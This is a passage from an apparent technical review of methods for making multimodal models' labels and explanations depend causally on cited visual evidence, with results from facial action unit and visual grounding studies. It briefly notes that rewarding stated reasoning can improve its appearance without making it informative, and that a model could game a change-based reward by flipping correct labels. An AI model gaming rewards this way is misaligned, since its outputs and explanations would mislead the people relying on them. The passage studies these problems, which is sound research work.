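| None | 56.5% | 61.5% | 75.1% |
| Label-only reward | 65.8% | 67.6% | 59.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on explanations | 74.5% | 79.3% | 65.7% |

Both kinds of training made the labels more accurate and the explanations truer to the image, but they also made the labels depend less on the cited evidence. Supervised fine-tuning also raised agreement between explanation and label by about nine points compared with no training.

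The last column counts any fall in probability, however small, so an edit with no systematic effect would score about 50%. In a control experiment, edits to the cited evidence scored 66.7%, random edits 46.1% and irrelevant edits 49.1%. The 59.2% after label-only training is therefore a weak sign that the label depends on the cited evidence.

Neither version was trained with a reward that checked evidence. The label-only version was trained only on the answer tokens, and the other on explanations that larger models wrote after seeing the correct labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that these explanations cited less important details along with decisive ones, and that the trained models learned to do the same. More generally, rewarding stated reasoning may make it look better without making it more informative.

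### Training a model to depend on facial action units

A developer can also directly train a model's label to depend on its stated evidence. In *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a small model that turns a face into one number between 0 and 1 for each action unit. A classifier sees only these numbers, so setting a unit's number to 0 switches that unit off.

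A graph lists the units that should matter for each class. During training, the researchers switch off each unit and measure the change, which is the score for the class before the switch minus the score after it. They add two penalties to the usual training objective:

penalty for a listed unit = max(0, γ − s · change)

penalty for an unlisted unit = change²

Here s is +1 if the unit supports the class and −1 if it counts against the class. The smallest change that avoids a penalty is γ. If γ is 1 and switching off a lowered brow reduces the score for anger by 0.3, the penalty is 0.7. The label therefore has to change when the model loses relevant evidence and stay the same when it loses irrelevant evidence.

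They first tested this on 48,398 video frames of 25 people with shoulder pain. A standard formula calculates pain from six action units, including a lowered brow and closed eyes, so the researchers knew which units should matter. They always tested on a person the model had not seen in training.

| Measure | Without the penalties | With the penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the units the model used and the six pain units | 0.08 | 0.57 |
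| Score moves the right way when a pain unit is off | 43% | 59% |
| Score stays nearly the same when another unit is off | 61% | 91% |
| Pain detection (AUC) | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The model without the penalties was better at detecting pain, but its accuracy did not reveal that it relied mostly on units outside the list of pain units. Training and testing used the same list, so the experiment shows that the reliance on pain units in the model with the penalties carried over to new people, but not that the model can discover which units matter.

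A second experiment used seven emotion classes and a graph that Huynh and colleagues learned from model-written annotations. The penalties raised agreement with this graph from 0.50 to 0.84. But only 24% of the units the model used were active in the face, compared with 27% without the penalties. When the researchers replaced the learned links between units and emotions with an established list, that share rose to 59%. A model trained on a deliberately scrambled graph followed that graph too. Training a model to depend on stated evidence can therefore tie a label to the wrong evidence if the reference is wrong.

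The researchers also attached a small language model to write the explanation. They first trained it only to name the active units. When they then switched off a relevant unit, the explanation stopped mentioning it only 6% of the time. Suppressing the words for inactive units raised this to 62%. The written explanation may therefore not depend on the evidence behind the label, even when the classifier uses the right evidence.

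This was supervised training of small models, and the researchers changed the models' internal numbers rather than the photographs. An ordinary multimodal model has no equivalent numbers to change, so the developer has to alter the image. *DeFacto* (2025) does this in reinforcement learning by adding copies of training images with the evidence hidden. It rewards the choice of region, the answer and the consistency between them. Zhu and colleagues explored rewarding a model for how much its output changes when they hide the decisive region. Rewarding any change is risky because a model could earn the reward by changing a correct label to an irrelevant one.

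### Looking in the right place is not enough

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Where to Look*, explain mathematically why a reward for correct evidence need not create dependence. They divide a response into a description of the image, p, and the reasoning that follows, r. The probability of the response is then

P(response) = P(p given image and question) · P(r given p and question)

Rewarding the description improves the first factor, but the second, which determines how the model uses the description, is still trained only on whether the final answer is right.

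GRPO also gives the reasoning some credit for a good box. But the reasoning can't change the score of a box the model has already drawn, so if the program adds the two scores, the box score doesn't push the reasoning in any direction on average. With a gate, a right label earns a higher reward after a correct box, but the reward is the same whether the model based the label on the scratch or the lamp.

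The formula also omits the image as an input to the reasoning, which it bases only on the description and the question. The model can still see the image, so it can write a correct description and then ignore it.

Lu and colleagues propose adding examples of how to get from the description to the answer. In one experiment, each group contained seven responses from a 7-billion-parameter model and one from a 32-billion-parameter model. Training used the larger model's response only if its answer was right, and gave more weight to the words the smaller model was least likely to write.

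Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 57.2% to 58.5% with GRPO and from 56.9% to 59.5% with DAPO. Without the word weights, the GRPO version scored 57.0%, so adding the larger model's responses did not raise accuracy by itself. The researchers did not hide or change any evidence to test whether the model's answers depended on it. The smaller model may have learned better reasoning from the larger one without relying more on its own descriptions.

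### Two explanations of the accuracy gains

Checking the evidence raised accuracy by 10 points in *VidForensics-M1* and by almost nine in Facial-R1. One explanation is that the reward discourages bad reasons. A response that reaches the right label by mistaking a reflection for damage earns less, so the model learns to judge by scratches. The other is that the annotations give the model more to learn from. The inspector's boxes show it what scratches look like, which could improve its labels even if no reward connects the evidence to the label.

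An older result suggests that training a model to use the correct evidence can raise its accuracy even when the choice of evidence isn't what helps. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined methods that trained models to answer questions using the image regions people considered important. One method raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% on a test designed to defeat guessing from the question. Training the model on irrelevant regions gave 48.0%, and random regions gave 48.1%. They concluded that the extra training objective had made the model guess less from the wording, and that the choice of regions didn't matter.

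Those models did not use reinforcement learning. The inspection study by Liao and colleagues gives some reason to expect a different result with it, because rewarding boxes helped much more than adding random numbers to the reward. However, swapping the reference boxes between photographs would test the effect of wrong boxes more directly than adding random numbers does.

*SpatialCORE* (Sultan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with questions about where things are. It rewards correct boxes more when the model is confident of the coordinates, and reduces the box reward when the answer is wrong. With 40% of the reference boxes corrupted, accuracy was 46.7%, which was 2.8 points above the untrained model. But the reward for right answers could explain that gain, and only a version rewarded for the label alone would show what the boxes contributed.

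To separate the two explanations, a developer could train three models on the same photographs:

- a model rewarded only for the label
- a model rewarded for the label in one task and for the box in another
- a model that gives the label and the box in one response, with a reward that depends on both

If the model with separate tasks is as accurate as the one with the combined reward, the information in the boxes is enough to explain the gain. If the combined reward gives higher accuracy, connecting the evidence to the label probably helps. The developer would need to give both models the same amount of training, because a separate task adds responses.

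*OmniVerifier-M1* includes all of these versions except the label-only one, and training on separate tasks gave slightly more accurate verdicts than the combined reward. This supports the view that the annotations simply give the model more to learn from. The results for individual skills also fit this view. With OmniVerifier-7B, accuracy on counting questions rose from 52.7% before training to 64.0% with the combined reward and 71.0% with separate tasks. Counting requires finding objects, which the model learns from the boxes. On maze questions, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.1% with separate tasks.

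PEARL suggests the same thing, since most of its improvement disappeared when the small questions about the image no longer contributed to training. But the combined reward in *OmniVerifier-M1* kept the model from learning from the boxes whenever its verdict was wrong, so that version may have done worse because it learned less from the same annotations.

Comparing the accuracy of all three models would not be enough to show whether the combined reward discourages choosing labels for bad reasons. The developer should also edit the scratch out of test photographs and count how often each model changes its label to "sound". If the combined reward works, the model trained with it should change its label more often than the model trained on separate tasks, including on parts photographed under the yellow lamp.
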